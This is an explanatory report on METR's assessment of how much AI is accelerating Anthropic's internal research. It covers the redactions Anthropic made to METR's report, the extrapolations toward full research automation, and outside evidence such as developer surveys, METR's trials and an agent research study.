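Bottlenecks could hold research back however much AI helped. METR foresaw no significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

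Others have extrapolated further. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads and concluded that the model would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both projections assume that recent trends continue and that no bottlenecks arise, and bottlenecks were among the things METR was least sure about.

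### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

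The public can therefore see many of METR's conclusions but much less of what led to them.

| What METR examined | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for unreleased models | How fast Anthropic's index rose, with a confidence interval |
| Figures for training computing power | METR's conclusion that these don't explain the acceleration |
| Staff interviews and polls | The general findings, the poll result and METR's doubts about it |
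| Possible bottlenecks | That METR saw no significant ones; Anthropic redacted the analysis |
| The data that Anthropic shared | A summary list; Anthropic redacted the detailed description |

The narrow redaction categories in Anthropic's October terms for embedded evaluators didn't apply to this report. METR states that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. McCandlish confirms, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

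So Anthropic didn't break its October promise by redacting so much, and the report isn't a good guide to how the newer terms will work. Some of the same evidence might still fall within the agreed categories for redaction, but METR could then say whether it thought each redaction was justified.

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said Anthropic was not revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

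His argument is strongest for evidence about methods. A rival that learned where AI had most improved Anthropic's research, and how, could copy the methods. The argument is weaker as a reason to hide how well the evidence supports METR's conclusions, although the same document may reveal both. Whatever Anthropic redacted, rivals can already learn from the published finding that using AI heavily in research can be worthwhile.

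METR acknowledged that readers of the report can't assess the evidence for themselves and must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Much of the unpublished evidence also has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another competent group might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same documents without either group making an obvious mistake.

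Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have allowed the report. He suggested that Congress should want the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then examine the evidence while keeping it from other developers.

A second METR report, published the same day, shows why access was useful despite the redactions. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, using both the public and private versions and other nonpublic data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which a reader with only that version would have had little chance of discovering.

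### What outsiders can learn without access

Public models alone give a misleading picture of the pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at these could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. The internal models don't fit that explanation. METR's data covered three recent internal models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders will be able to check part of METR's estimate, but only months later.

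Researchers can also work from the figures that companies choose to publish. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much a researcher's total output there had grown. Thomas Kwa works at METR, but he was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed. He assumed that the extra code was as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Under that assumption and standard economic ones, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

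A common formula from economics illustrates the reasoning. Suppose output depends on code with weight a and on all other work with weight 1 − a. If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by 8ᵃ. Output therefore doubles if a is one third, rises 2.8-fold if a is one half, and rises only 1.5-fold if a is one fifth.

The result also depends heavily on the quality of the code. If half of it is padding, the useful increase is fourfold, and with a weight of one third, output rises to about 1.6 times its previous level. Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but they can't inspect the code. Even a correct estimate would cover only the output of individual researchers, who may have to wait longer for computing power to run their extra experiments.

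Surveys of people outside the frontier companies have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's polls. METR's *Featured Research* summarises one in which 349 technical workers reported that AI tools had made their work more valuable, with a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

Experiments should be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. METR's 2025 trial compared tasks done with and without AI, and found that AI had slowed developers down even though they thought it had sped them up. In METR's follow-up (2026), the developers and tasks weren't typical, and cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Some developers also chose different kinds of task when they could use AI agents, and some produced work of different quality, so the time saved on a given task is a poor measure of how much more useful work gets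 done.

Kirgis and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

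This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. A system that can do the engineering but can't produce research that experts accept could still save a researcher a lot of time if someone with good judgement directs it. The study tested whether agents could do the research alone, so it is evidence that those models can't fully automate research, but it provides little evidence about how much they help.

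Two papers are also too few to support a general conclusion, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own research questions. The agents ran on commercially available models, and Anthropic finished training the first of its three stronger internal models in the month the study came out.
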